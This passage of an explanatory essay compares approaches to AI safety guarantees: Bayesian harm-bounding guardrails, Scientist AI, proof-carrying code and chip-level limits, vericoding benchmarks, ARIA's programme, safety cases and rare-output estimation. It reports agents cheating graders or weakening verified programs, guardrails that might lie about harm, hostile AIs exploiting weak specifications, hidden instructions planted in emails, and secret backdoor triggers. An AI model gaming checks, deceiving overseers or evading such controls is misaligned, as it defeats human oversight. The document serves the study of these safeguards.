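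A positive quantity that never rises on average is unlikely to climb far above its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If buyers had more than a 1% chance of seeing the share reach 100 times what they paid, they could plan to sell at that point and profit on average, which is impossible if the price never rises on average. Ville's inequality, published in 1939, states that the chance of the quantity ever reaching a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. Here the quantity is 1/posterior for the true theory, which starts at 1/prior, so setting λ = 1/(δ × prior) makes that chance at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

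Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1%, and δ is also 1%. The inverse of the theory's posterior starts at 100, and the chance that it ever reaches 10,000 is at most 100/10,000, or 1%. With 99% confidence, the posterior therefore always stays above 0.01%. If it does, the guardrail can exclude every theory below that threshold, and the highest probability of harm predicted by any remaining theory will be at least the true probability. Because the posteriors add up to 100%, no more than 10,000 theories can be above the threshold at once. The 99% applies to all actions at all times together, so the risk of having excluded the true theory doesn't accumulate with each decision.

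The paper uses a slightly longer list, which includes a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones. Here α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior. A smaller α keeps more theories and makes the guardrail more cautious.

To choose α, the designers need a figure for the prior of the true theory, but they don't know which theory is true. If the list of theories is finite, they can use the smallest prior on it. But if they start with a million equally plausible theories, the threshold for 99% confidence drops to one in 100 million, and far-fetched theories remain under consideration for a long time.

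### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten visible features, randomly switched on or off. A hidden, random list determines which features pay. A lever's average payout is the number of its features that pay, and individual payouts vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, so the player has 1,024 theories with equal priors.

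If a payout exceeds a fixed threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The threshold is roughly what the best lever pays on average, so the levers that pay best are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 pulls. Before each pull, the guardrail blocks every lever whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a cutoff. If every lever is blocked, the game ends.

The researchers ran 10,000 games and compared the two cautious guardrails with one that averages over the theories and one that is given the true theory. With a small α, the guardrail for dependent data blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The guardrail for independent data was about as restrictive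 as the dependent-data guardrail with a small α, although its assumptions did not hold in this game.

Each theory's prior is 1/1,024, so 99% confidence requires an α below about 0.00001, and an α above 0.001 carries no guarantee. The guarantee therefore holds only for very cautious values of α. Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions when the cutoff was 10%, because 25 pulls, each with a 10% chance of an explosion, give a 93% chance of at least one. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* calls these toy settings, where the Bayesian calculations can be done exactly.

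### Too much caution and too many theories

Some alarming theories fit the data perfectly, such as the theory that the tank will behave normally until Tuesday and then explode the next time the heater comes on. Until Tuesday, this theory makes the same predictions as the true theory, so no observation before then can count against it. If its prior was high enough to put it on the list, the guardrail will block heating on Tuesday, and there is a similar theory about Wednesday. The bound ensures that the guardrail doesn't underestimate harm, but it doesn't limit how much the guardrail can overestimate it. Bengio and colleagues list this first among six open problems, and suggest that a mentor could show the AI which behaviour is harmless.

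Caution can help when the data cannot separate two theories of harm. Suppose one theory defines harm as water above 49 degrees, and another defines it as a thermometer reading above 49. The two agree while the thermometer works, but an AI that settled on the thermometer theory might treat breaking the thermometer as harmless. With a small enough α, both theories probably remain on the list, so the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

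A program can go through 1,024 theories one by one, but a theory covering everything relevant to a real decision would be enormous, and there would be far too many such theories to list. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the posteriors and searching for a cautious theory by sampling. They point out that the network will make errors, and that an AI proposing actions might learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates. The theorem does not cover the network's estimates unless someone also bounds their error.

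Tests of cruder guardrails suggest that these drawbacks occur in practice. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examined language-model agents that used a world model to predict the consequences of their actions. Giving the predictions more influence did not steadily make the agents safer. Using them to restrict an agent's actions sometimes gave useful protection, but the benefit varied with the model and the environment. Doing so could also reduce the number of tasks completed, and it required much more computing. These guardrails did not search for the most alarming credible theory, so the results give reason for caution about prediction in general but do not test the theorem.

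### When every theory is wrong

The assumption that the true theory is on the list is called *realizability*. It is plausible for the tank but almost certainly false for the world as a whole, because no theory small enough for the AI to work with exactly describes a world that contains the AI itself and other machines at least as complicated.

Bengio and colleagues use a fair coin and two false theories to show what can go wrong. One theory gives heads a 60% chance and the other gives it 40%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When heads are 12 ahead, the 60% theory has a posterior probability of over 99%. But as the tosses continue, the lead wanders without limit in both directions, so the posterior repeatedly swings between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

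The harm bound fails too. Suppose heads means harm, so the true risk is 50%. With priors of 50% and δ of 1%, the guardrail ignores theories whose posterior probability is below 0.5%. Once tails are 14 ahead, the 60% theory has a posterior of 0.34%, so the guardrail ignores it and reports a risk of at most 40%. This is certain to happen if the tosses go on long enough, although the formula appeared to limit the chance of such a mistake to 1%.

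When the data are independent, the posterior usually settles on the theories closest to the truth. Closeness is measured by how well a theory predicts all the data, so a theory that predicts ordinary days very well can still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

Bayesian prediction keeps some of its value without realizability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that if we treat the theories as experts, their mixture will never predict much worse than the best expert, and its total extra loss depends only on that expert's prior. But the known results about choosing good *actions* assume realizability. Even the prediction result requires that the experts can be listed. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) describes a collection, necessarily too large to list, for which every Bayesian mixture falls behind the best expert by an amount that grows in proportion to time, although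 a different kind of predictor does not.

### Theories that describe only part of the world

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, tries to rely on a weaker assumption. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single distribution, and it counts as true if the set contains the real one. The hypothesis "the chance of heads is somewhere between 40% and 60%, and may change from toss to toss" is true of the fair coin, even though neither of the two exact theories was. A hypothesis can also be incomplete. For example, "every second toss is heads" specifies the result of half the tosses and leaves the others open.

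The agent judges a policy by how well the policy does under the worst distribution in the set, as the tank's owner did with the sticking switch. Unlike the owner, the agent starts with many such sets and learns from experience which of them hold.

The main theorems so far limit *regret*, which is how much less the agent earns than it could have guaranteed itself had it known the true hypothesis from the start. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) considers a slot machine where each lever has a set of possible distributions. It proves that total regret over N pulls grows no faster than roughly √N, so with 100 times as many pulls, the limit on regret per pull is about ten times smaller. The bound holds on average over possible runs, and the agent has to know N in advance. It is also unclear when a computer could run the method efficiently.

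*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the approach to more general decisions, including tasks with several steps. In one of its examples, a hypothesis consists of a recommended action for each situation and a lower bound on the average sum of the reward and a score for where that action leads. The hypothesis is useful even though it covers no other actions and is far from a full description of the world. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage for agents of this kind in the worst case.

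This weakens the realizability assumption a great deal but does not remove it, since at least one of the agent's hypotheses must still be true. A very loose hypothesis is more likely to be true but may rule out almost nothing. Low regret is also a weaker guarantee than safety. An agent can achieve it by trying every action a few times, which is unsafe if even one of those actions could be catastrophic. Nobody has yet turned these results into a bound on harm for an AI acting in the real world.

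### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would form theories about the world and use them to give probabilistic answers to questions, without acting on its own. It could serve as a guardrail for other AIs by estimating how likely each proposed action is to cause harm. LawZero, a non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing it. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* compares the system to the law of gravity, which describes how an apple falls without any preference about where it lands.

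A guardrail with a hidden goal could lie about harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a suitable training method would almost never produce such a guardrail. The training data would label most sentences as things that somebody said. For example, "The Earth is flat" would become "this person wrote that the Earth is flat", which is true. The network has to explain why people write what they write, and in doing so it must consider whether their claims are true. Users can then ask whether a claim is true, instead of what a person would say. The training also never rewards an answer for its effects on the world, a condition the paper calls *consequence invariance*.

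Its main theorem has a simple form:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

The proof groups randomly initialised networks by how far their answers are from the correct Bayesian posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous network would be at most one in a million. The proof just adds up the groups, so the strength of the bound depends on how small C and R are, and according to the paper, nobody can calculate either directly.

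The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a chatbot can gradually harm 100 people only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of networks made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one network in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. This calculation is an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. In practice, a network that underrates one kind of psychological harm would probably make most of those mistakes together. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous networks in one group, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

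The 2026 theorem also defines "dangerous" in a special way, by the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign from the same data. A predictor that approves a poisonous chemical can therefore count as safe if nothing in the data suggests that the chemical is poisonous. The 2024 theorem limited real harm, provided the true theory was on the list. The 2026 theorem drops that condition but no longer limits real harm. It also replaces the search for the most alarming theory with a single estimate of the probability of harm and a safety margin. This brings it closer to Yudkowsky's early aim of proving what an AI will try to do, though it uses statistics about training rather than a proof about one program. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case resting on assumptions, and excludes deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger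 agents built on the predictor.

Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he doesn't need a mathematical formula for harm, which he considers essentially impossible where people are involved. If a description of harm has several meanings, the predictor should spread its probability among them, and the guardrail will probably refuse the request. He also said that the guarantees require training a network from scratch. LawZero can't afford that at the largest scale, so it plans to begin by adjusting existing models, which loses the guarantees. In the short term, these adjusted models would guard AIs that other companies have trained, which is the use the mathematics supports least. Bengio thinks that no imperfect guardrail can hold against a fully adversarial agent, so he eventually wants to train the agent and the guardrail together.

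Critics doubt that prediction and action can be kept so far apart. The LessWrong post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of someone who asks how to cure cancer and receives a plan that includes building an agent to do it. The guardrail is supposed to catch this by predicting what would happen if the answer were released, but that requires predicting what people will do with the plan. In a discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, another critic argued that a powerful enough system would form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its model of the world could have the same effect as lasting goals. Consequence invariance removes one reason for such goals to develop, which is reward for results. It doesn't rule out their arising by accident, which is why the theorem needs C to be small.

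The LessWrong post also argues that a system that never acts cannot learn what causes what, because the same correlations fit many causal explanations. A commenter replied that causes generally come before their effects, and that people are usually right when they describe causes in writing. Bengio answers that the system can learn from records of what other agents did and what followed, and could recommend experiments after a guardrail has checked their risk. These replies cover a lot of ordinary knowledge, but they help least with an action that nobody has tried before, because there are no records of its effects and testing it might itself cause a disaster.

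## The view that proofs should be kept to software, hardware and simple devices

A guardrail such as Bengio's has to predict how an AI's actions will affect the world, and some advocates of proof would rather not depend on that prediction. They would let an untrusted AI write programs and design devices, and use only those with a checked proof. In the tank example, the AI would supply a switching rule and a proof that the rule keeps the water at or below 49 degrees. The owner would check the proof, install the rule and never connect the AI to the heater. Nobody would have to know the AI's goals, and E would describe a tank of water instead of a society.

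### Proof-carrying code

The plan in *Provably safe systems* relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. One proof checker is only about 300 lines long, so people can read all of it, and even a superintelligence couldn't get a false theorem past a correct checker. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write both the program and the proof, but not the checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro's main tool is *proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. In their plan, AI systems discover useful algorithms and knowledge, then rewrite them as proof-carrying code. A worldwide industry standard would make powerful hardware run only programs that carry a suitable proof. They compare this to the approval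 of new drugs, except that the chips would enforce the rules.

Nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms would get this protection first, followed by AI chips and the factories that make them. Drones and DNA synthesisers would also refuse to operate without a proof. Chips could limit the AIs that run on them, too:

- A "mortal" AI has an expiry date, after which the chip's clock stops it from running.
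- A "geofenced" AI runs only while the chip's satellite receiver shows that it is in a permitted place.
- A "throttled" AI needs a steady supply of digital tokens, so whoever issues the tokens can slow it down or shut it off.

The proposal's main attraction is that none of these limits requires a definition of human benefit. For computer security, S can be as simple as "nobody gets in without valid credentials". But a simple specification can leave out something important, such as whether the credentials are hard to guess. As an example of poor security, Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code preventing an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that the missiles launch only with the right code would not have protected against somebody who tried eight zeros.

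A proof about a device also has to model some physics. The geofence works only if the satellite receiver gives the true position, and an attacker with a transmitter may be able to fake the signal. Tegmark and Omohundro list trustworthy sensors and tamper detection among the unsolved problems. E is much smaller for a simple device than for a chatbot, but it has to include everything an attacker could do to the device.

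Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only path to controllable advanced AI. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They reason that since a computer has a finite number of states, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a hostile AI may find out how. That is correct for a complete formal description of the computer, but the proof may be far too long for anyone to find or store. A memory of only 300 bits has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a design could be safe even if no proof of its safety is much shorter than a check of every state. The argument is a good reason to choose designs with short proofs, but it doesn't show that every system without a usable proof is unsafe.

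In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes that people stop planning to deploy the most powerful neural networks. They would instead let the networks learn, then have them export what they had learned as verified code. Tegmark says that if Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the program rather than sit at the controls. He conjectures that more intelligent systems can export a larger share of what they know. The 2023 paper raised this relationship as a concern, because an AI able to export all its knowledge might already be as capable as the AIs that people were trying to control. It suggested that a second AI could instead extract the knowledge by analysing the first one's network.

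Even if a network's knowledge of how to recognise pedestrians could be exported perfectly into readable code, proving the code correct would require a specification. A rocket has a definite destination, but nobody has formally defined what a pedestrian looks like on camera, so nobody could prove that the code recognises pedestrians correctly.

### Vericoding

Tegmark and others call it *vericoding* when an AI writes a program and its proof from a formal specification. They contrast it with "vibe coding", where someone describes a program in ordinary language and accepts whatever the AI writes. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 specifications collected from existing benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical software.

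One task is to write a program that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits, and to prove that it meets its specification. The specification requires the answer to contain only zeros and ones, and its value to equal the sum of the inputs. A checker either accepts the AI's program and proof or returns error messages, and the AI usually gets five attempts. The researchers also block shortcuts, such as a command that tells the checker to assume what the AI was supposed to prove.

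Nine language models attempted the tasks in three programming languages. Dafny and Verus use an automatic solver for much of the logical work, while proofs in Lean usually have to be written out in more detail.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus (for programs in Rust) | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Tegmark quotes the higher figures. They fairly measure what people could get by running all nine models, since the checker identifies the successes, but they overstate what any one model could do. The same is true of the 96% he reports on an easier task, where the program already exists and the AI only has to help the checker verify it. That figure is the share of problems that at least one model solved, while the best single model scored 68% in June 2024 and 89% about a year later.

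Most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on something closer to real software: 43 Lean projects with several interconnected modules and 2,705 specifications in all. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, had 90 minutes for each project. It met 87% of the specifications but fully completed only 27 projects. The specifications it missed often depended on facts connecting many parts of a project, which the agent had to discover and prove separately. The tasks differ from those of 2025, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but progress has clearly been rapid, and stronger models have come out since.

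### Stating the right theorem

Formal verification was rare for decades mainly because it took much more human labour than ordinary programming. AI now produces code faster than people can review it. Ammann cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would have taken an engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. AI has also greatly reduced the labour needed to produce proofs. In 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of famous open problems in mathematics, so finding proofs is less and less of a bottleneck.

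But mathematicians already agree on how to state a famous open problem. For a new program, somebody has to write the statement to be proved, and Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that this is now the main difficulty. If a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number gone. An AI could prove a program correct under either reading, but only the user knows which one is right.

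Experts also miss gaps in specifications. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the answer to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated test found the gap by altering correct answers and checking whether the specification rejected the altered versions.

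Another remedy is to show the user examples on which different candidate programs disagree. In a study of 15 professional developers, a system that did this raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. This method works because people can easily recognise the right answer for a short list, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a rule for a whole power grid had left something out.

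The newest results show that an accepted proof doesn't guarantee a useful program. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method for generating verified Dafny programs. On one set of small programming tasks, the checker accepted 99.1% of the results, but about 95% of the accepted programs stated no required property of their output. For those programs, the checker had confirmed such things as that they would finish running, but not that they would give the right answers, so 99.1% is not the share of programs proved correct. The method's own example prompt contained no such output property either, so the AI wasn't cheating by leaving it out.

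Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that ties every program to a separately written specification. Even then, 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests, which suggests that some of the specifications were too weak or wrong.

A specification can also require correct answers and still permit a program that is too slow or uses too much memory to be practical. In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI agent produced verified programs for 52 out of 100 tasks of medium difficulty. When the researchers translated these programs into Python and ran the original tests, only 6 passed. Of the others, 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory. The translation may have contributed to these failures, but proving that a program gives correct answers doesn't establish how long it takes to run. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which agents had replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one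 that was easier to verify.

AI can help people find bad specifications as well. Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to meet or that the reference program was wrong, and these proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method can't expose a specification that is merely too weak, because such a specification is easy to meet. In the vericoding benchmark, Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations from another language. So in about a quarter of the inspected successes, the AI had proved something other than what people intended.

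### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, the programme that Dalrymple started, began with the more ambitious plan of certifying what an AI does in the physical world. The goal in its original thesis, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would verify the AI's outputs. The planned applications included energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Another goal was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

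ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning, and planned to pay up to five teams to prepare full proposals over three and a half months. It cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple told ARIA in November 2025 that he would probably have chosen none of the teams, because he now expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same capabilities soon. The £18 million went into general tools for modelling and proof.

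According to the new thesis of May 2026, the programme also changed course because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It turned to making society harder to attack, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple added that software projects give results faster than physical ones. His leading idea was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections used to run over dedicated wires but now often use the internet. An American project had already tested verified software, including seL4, on a helicopter.

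Ammann's programme has a total budget of £59 million and is funding eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals in ARIA's *funding opportunities* offers £20 million for such work, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team. A separate team will attack the finished systems, which is sensible because attackers can test the assumptions a proof depends on. Ammann says in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard", even when AI speeds up the search for proofs.

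The reasons given for the change of course don't amount to an admission that nobody can model the physical world well enough. The cancelled work was about developing AI systems, and the programme doesn't report having built a model of a power grid and found its bounds too loose. It still plans to move on to physical systems, and its list of possible applications includes robots that work among people.

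Still, people who strongly believe in the approach and had money to spend on it decided that work on software would produce useful results sooner. Their decision is some evidence that physical guarantees are harder or slower to produce. The programme ends in late 2027, so little time remains to show otherwise.

### A lock that nobody can pick

*Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) proposes a much smaller physical test, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. In an ordinary lock, the part that senses the key's shape also checks whether the shape is right, and lockpickers exploit this. Omohundro suggests separating these functions so that nothing an attacker can reach reveals the correct shape. The proof would still need a model of the lock's moving parts and a definition of picking. One commenter asked whether a key-shaped device with adjustable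 cuts and pressure sensors would count as a pick.

Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux" and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. Ben Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless somebody has formally verified that a lock design cannot be mechanically picked, and has made at least three copies of the lock.
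- If the lock exists, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick it and failed, for instance in an open challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON. Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each of them gives half the stake to charity.
- The design must be public and allow at least a thousand different keys.

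At those odds, Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning is about 9%. He later put it below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. The discussion of the bet mentions no verified design, let alone three copies. The first deadline is at the end of December 2026.

If the deadline passes without a lock, Hatfield-Dodds will have been right about what people would do, but that will be little evidence about whether such a lock is possible. A serious attempt that failed would be much stronger evidence. The lack of attempts does count against the hope that proofs about physical devices would quickly become routine, because a lock is small, useful and easy to test.

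### Competition and the systems left out

The researcher who told Omohundro that an AI limited to proved outputs would be uncompetitive was objecting to a rule covering every potentially dangerous application. The objection is much weaker for a narrower rule. A railway might accept a slower signalling program in return for a proof that two trains can never be on the same stretch of track. Tegmark and Omohundro expected no loss of speed, because they think neural networks have an advantage in learning but not in running what they have learned. The slow programs in *AxDafny* don't support this so far, though better AI may find programs that are both fast and easy to verify.

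The objection is strongest for work that has no formal specification, such as writing an essay or advising a customer. A company that gave up such work would lose business to one that didn't. Tegmark and Omohundro answer with the hardware standard, which would bind everyone. But Goldhaber and Omohundro reject a pause in AI development partly because China or another country could carry on, and a hardware standard has the same weakness, because a country that makes its own chips could leave out the checks. Ammann's thesis concludes that timely agreement on gatekeepers is unlikely, and agreement on what every powerful chip may run seems at least as hard to reach.

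Using proofs to protect infrastructure avoids this problem, because a company loses little by installing a better firewall, whatever its competitors do. But it does much less to control AI. One commenter pointed out that proving a voting system or a prediction market works as designed wouldn't stop an AI from creating a biological weapon, so such proofs couldn't replace a pause. Omohundro answered that these projects were only a first stage, and that verified hardware could later limit the world's total computing power and prevent uncontrolled self-improvement. Another commenter thought that building the infrastructure would take 5 to 10 years, even with powerful AI to help and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

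The AI that writes the verified programs also remains unverified. If it were hostile, it could write programs that exploit gaps in the specifications, each with a valid proof. Current models already take shortcuts. In *Vero*, the grader rejected the strongest agent's work as cheating on 14% of the specifications the agent failed to meet. A grader can catch forbidden shortcuts, but a valid proof that a program meets a weak specification doesn't break the grader's rules.

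Engineers could try to contain the AI by proving that the software around it releases only programs whose proofs have been checked. This would be a theorem about ordinary software, and much easier to state than one about the AI's goals. But it would cover only an AI that does nothing except write such programs. A chatbot has to send unverified sentences to millions of people, and an agent that runs errands on the internet has to deal with websites and companies that nobody has modelled.

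## The view that safety should rest on tests and argued evidence

Companies already deploy chatbots and internet agents without proof that they are safe, and somebody has to decide whether each one is safe enough to use. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who took the sceptical side of the bet on the lock, would base that decision on whatever evidence works in practice, including proof.

Hatfield-Dodds comes to this view from software testing, where he maintained Hypothesis, a tool with about a million users. A programmer states a property that should always hold, such as that sorting a list never changes its length, and the tool runs the program on many random inputs to look for a counterexample. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the program, and what happens in reality, and says that each gap between them is hard to close. A proof connects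 the program to the specification. Hypothesis skips the specification and checks the properties against the running program.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks that even a proof about the program is infeasible for large AI models, and that treating a network's rounded numbers as exact would make the conclusion irrelevant. He likes the idea of having AI write verified software, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for making general AI safe, partly because he too expects the approach to be uncompetitive at some tasks. A tool that only gives advice also becomes an agent as soon as somebody adds a loop that prompts it for the next action and carries that action out.

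Hatfield-Dodds's alternative starts with threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong, why it might, and what would prevent it. Suppose a shop wants an AI agent to answer emails and issue refunds. A customer might hide instructions in an email, so the shop tests the agent on hostile emails and caps the refunds. The employee who checks the agent's decisions might stop reading them after months without a mistake, so the manager adds a few deliberate errors to see whether the employee notices. This last precaution tests the employee rather than the program, which fits Hatfield-Dodds's view that safety depends on the whole system. He recommends the opening chapters of *Engineering a Safer World* by Nancy Leveson, who signed the letter against Fetzer.

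The shop can do all this without a formal model of its customers. But a list of threats can leave out the moon as easily as a formal model can, and no computer will check whether the precautions are enough.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment", according to the standard definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers already use safety cases for cars that rely on machine learning, for healthcare and for high-rise buildings.

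For the water tank, the main claim might be that the tank is safe enough to use in a family house for a year. The owner could support it like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| If the parts work as modelled, the controller keeps the water at or below 49 degrees | The checked proof |
| The heater warms the water by at most 2 degrees a minute | Timings on the installed tank |
| If the switch sticks, a separate cut-off breaks the circuit | 200 trials without a failure |
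| If the alarm sounds, somebody will turn off the power | Instructions beside the tank and a practice run |

A reviewer might ask what happens when somebody has drained half the tank, since half the water warms twice as fast. The owner's timings don't cover that case, and the proof assumes the tank is full. The owner could fit a valve that keeps it full, then add a claim about the valve and evidence that it works. A safety case can therefore include a proof and show what else has to be true for the proof to be useful.

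AI developers began to adopt the method in 2025. That February, Google DeepMind (2025) announced rules requiring a safety case for models with certain dangerous capabilities. The case must show that the model's makers have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level, and the model goes on general release only if a governance body inside the company reviews and approves the case. In September, the company said it was extending these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that are very capable at AI research, because such use can also be dangerous.

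In October 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a pilot version of such a case. It covered sabotage, meaning actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk to be "very low, but not completely negligible". It wanted to find gaps in its safety strategy and to practise internal and outside review before its own policy required such a case.

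The outside reviewer was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version. In February 2026, another Anthropic report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. After reading that report and some non-public material, METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR was judging the argument, so its criticism doesn't mean that it found the risk to be high.

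This episode is a point in the format's favor, because an outsider could find an argument inadequate and say so publicly. It also shows how much a safety case differs from proof-carrying code, which a computer can check. People have to read a safety case and may disagree about it, and those who write it usually work for the company that wants to release the model. Outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case arguing that a model was unable to scheme against its developers also raised new concerns, which affected the decisions the case could support.

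### Explanations that can be revised

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, is looking for arguments that a computer can evaluate but that don't have to meet the standard of proof. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small network on a simple task and then proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. The longest proof checked every possible input and gave the exact accuracy. The shortest showed only that the accuracy was at least 0%. Proofs in between used some understanding of how the network worked, but shorter ones gave looser bounds.

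The Center expects this trade-off to make proofs about large networks unworkable. As with Omohundro's ranges, the allowances for the worst case add up, even where the interactions between parts of a network are unimportant. Proving that no important interaction exists is often extremely difficult. For example, mathematicians have not proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although they have no reason to doubt it.

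A *heuristic explanation* assumes there is no hidden pattern until somebody points one out. For example, one might treat the digits of π as random and estimate that a tenth of them are zeros. That estimate changes if somebody finds a pattern, but a correct proof stays correct regardless of later discoveries, as long as its axioms hold.

The Center illustrates the idea with a circuit that has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations. If each output were the toss of a fair coin, this result would carry 256 bits of surprise, one for each toss. Somebody then notices that the last component outputs "true" if either half of the circuit does. If the two halves were random, the circuit would output "true" three-quarters of the time, so the surprise falls to about 107 bits, including one bit for the observation itself. Closer inspection shows that the bottom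 half always gives the opposite answer to the top half. Describing the matching components takes 23 bits, and the result then carries no further surprise.

The last explanation is also a proof, but the one about the final component only gives a reason to expect "true" more often. The Center wants computers to search for explanations with the lowest total surprise, then use them to estimate how a network will behave on untested inputs.

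### Estimating rare outputs

The most important use would be to estimate the chance of a catastrophic output that is too rare to appear in tests. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ trials to measure that directly, but about 3 million trials are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them.

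Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They chose single words or word fragments that a model outputs with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

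The best methods searched for inputs that produced the rare output and corrected for how unlikely those inputs were. These methods fail when the search can't find such an input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. A search could likewise fail to find a secret phrase that triggers bad behaviour.

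Another method split the model's final internal state for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real cases into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it works properly only if the parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be. The method did better than random testing but worse than the searches.

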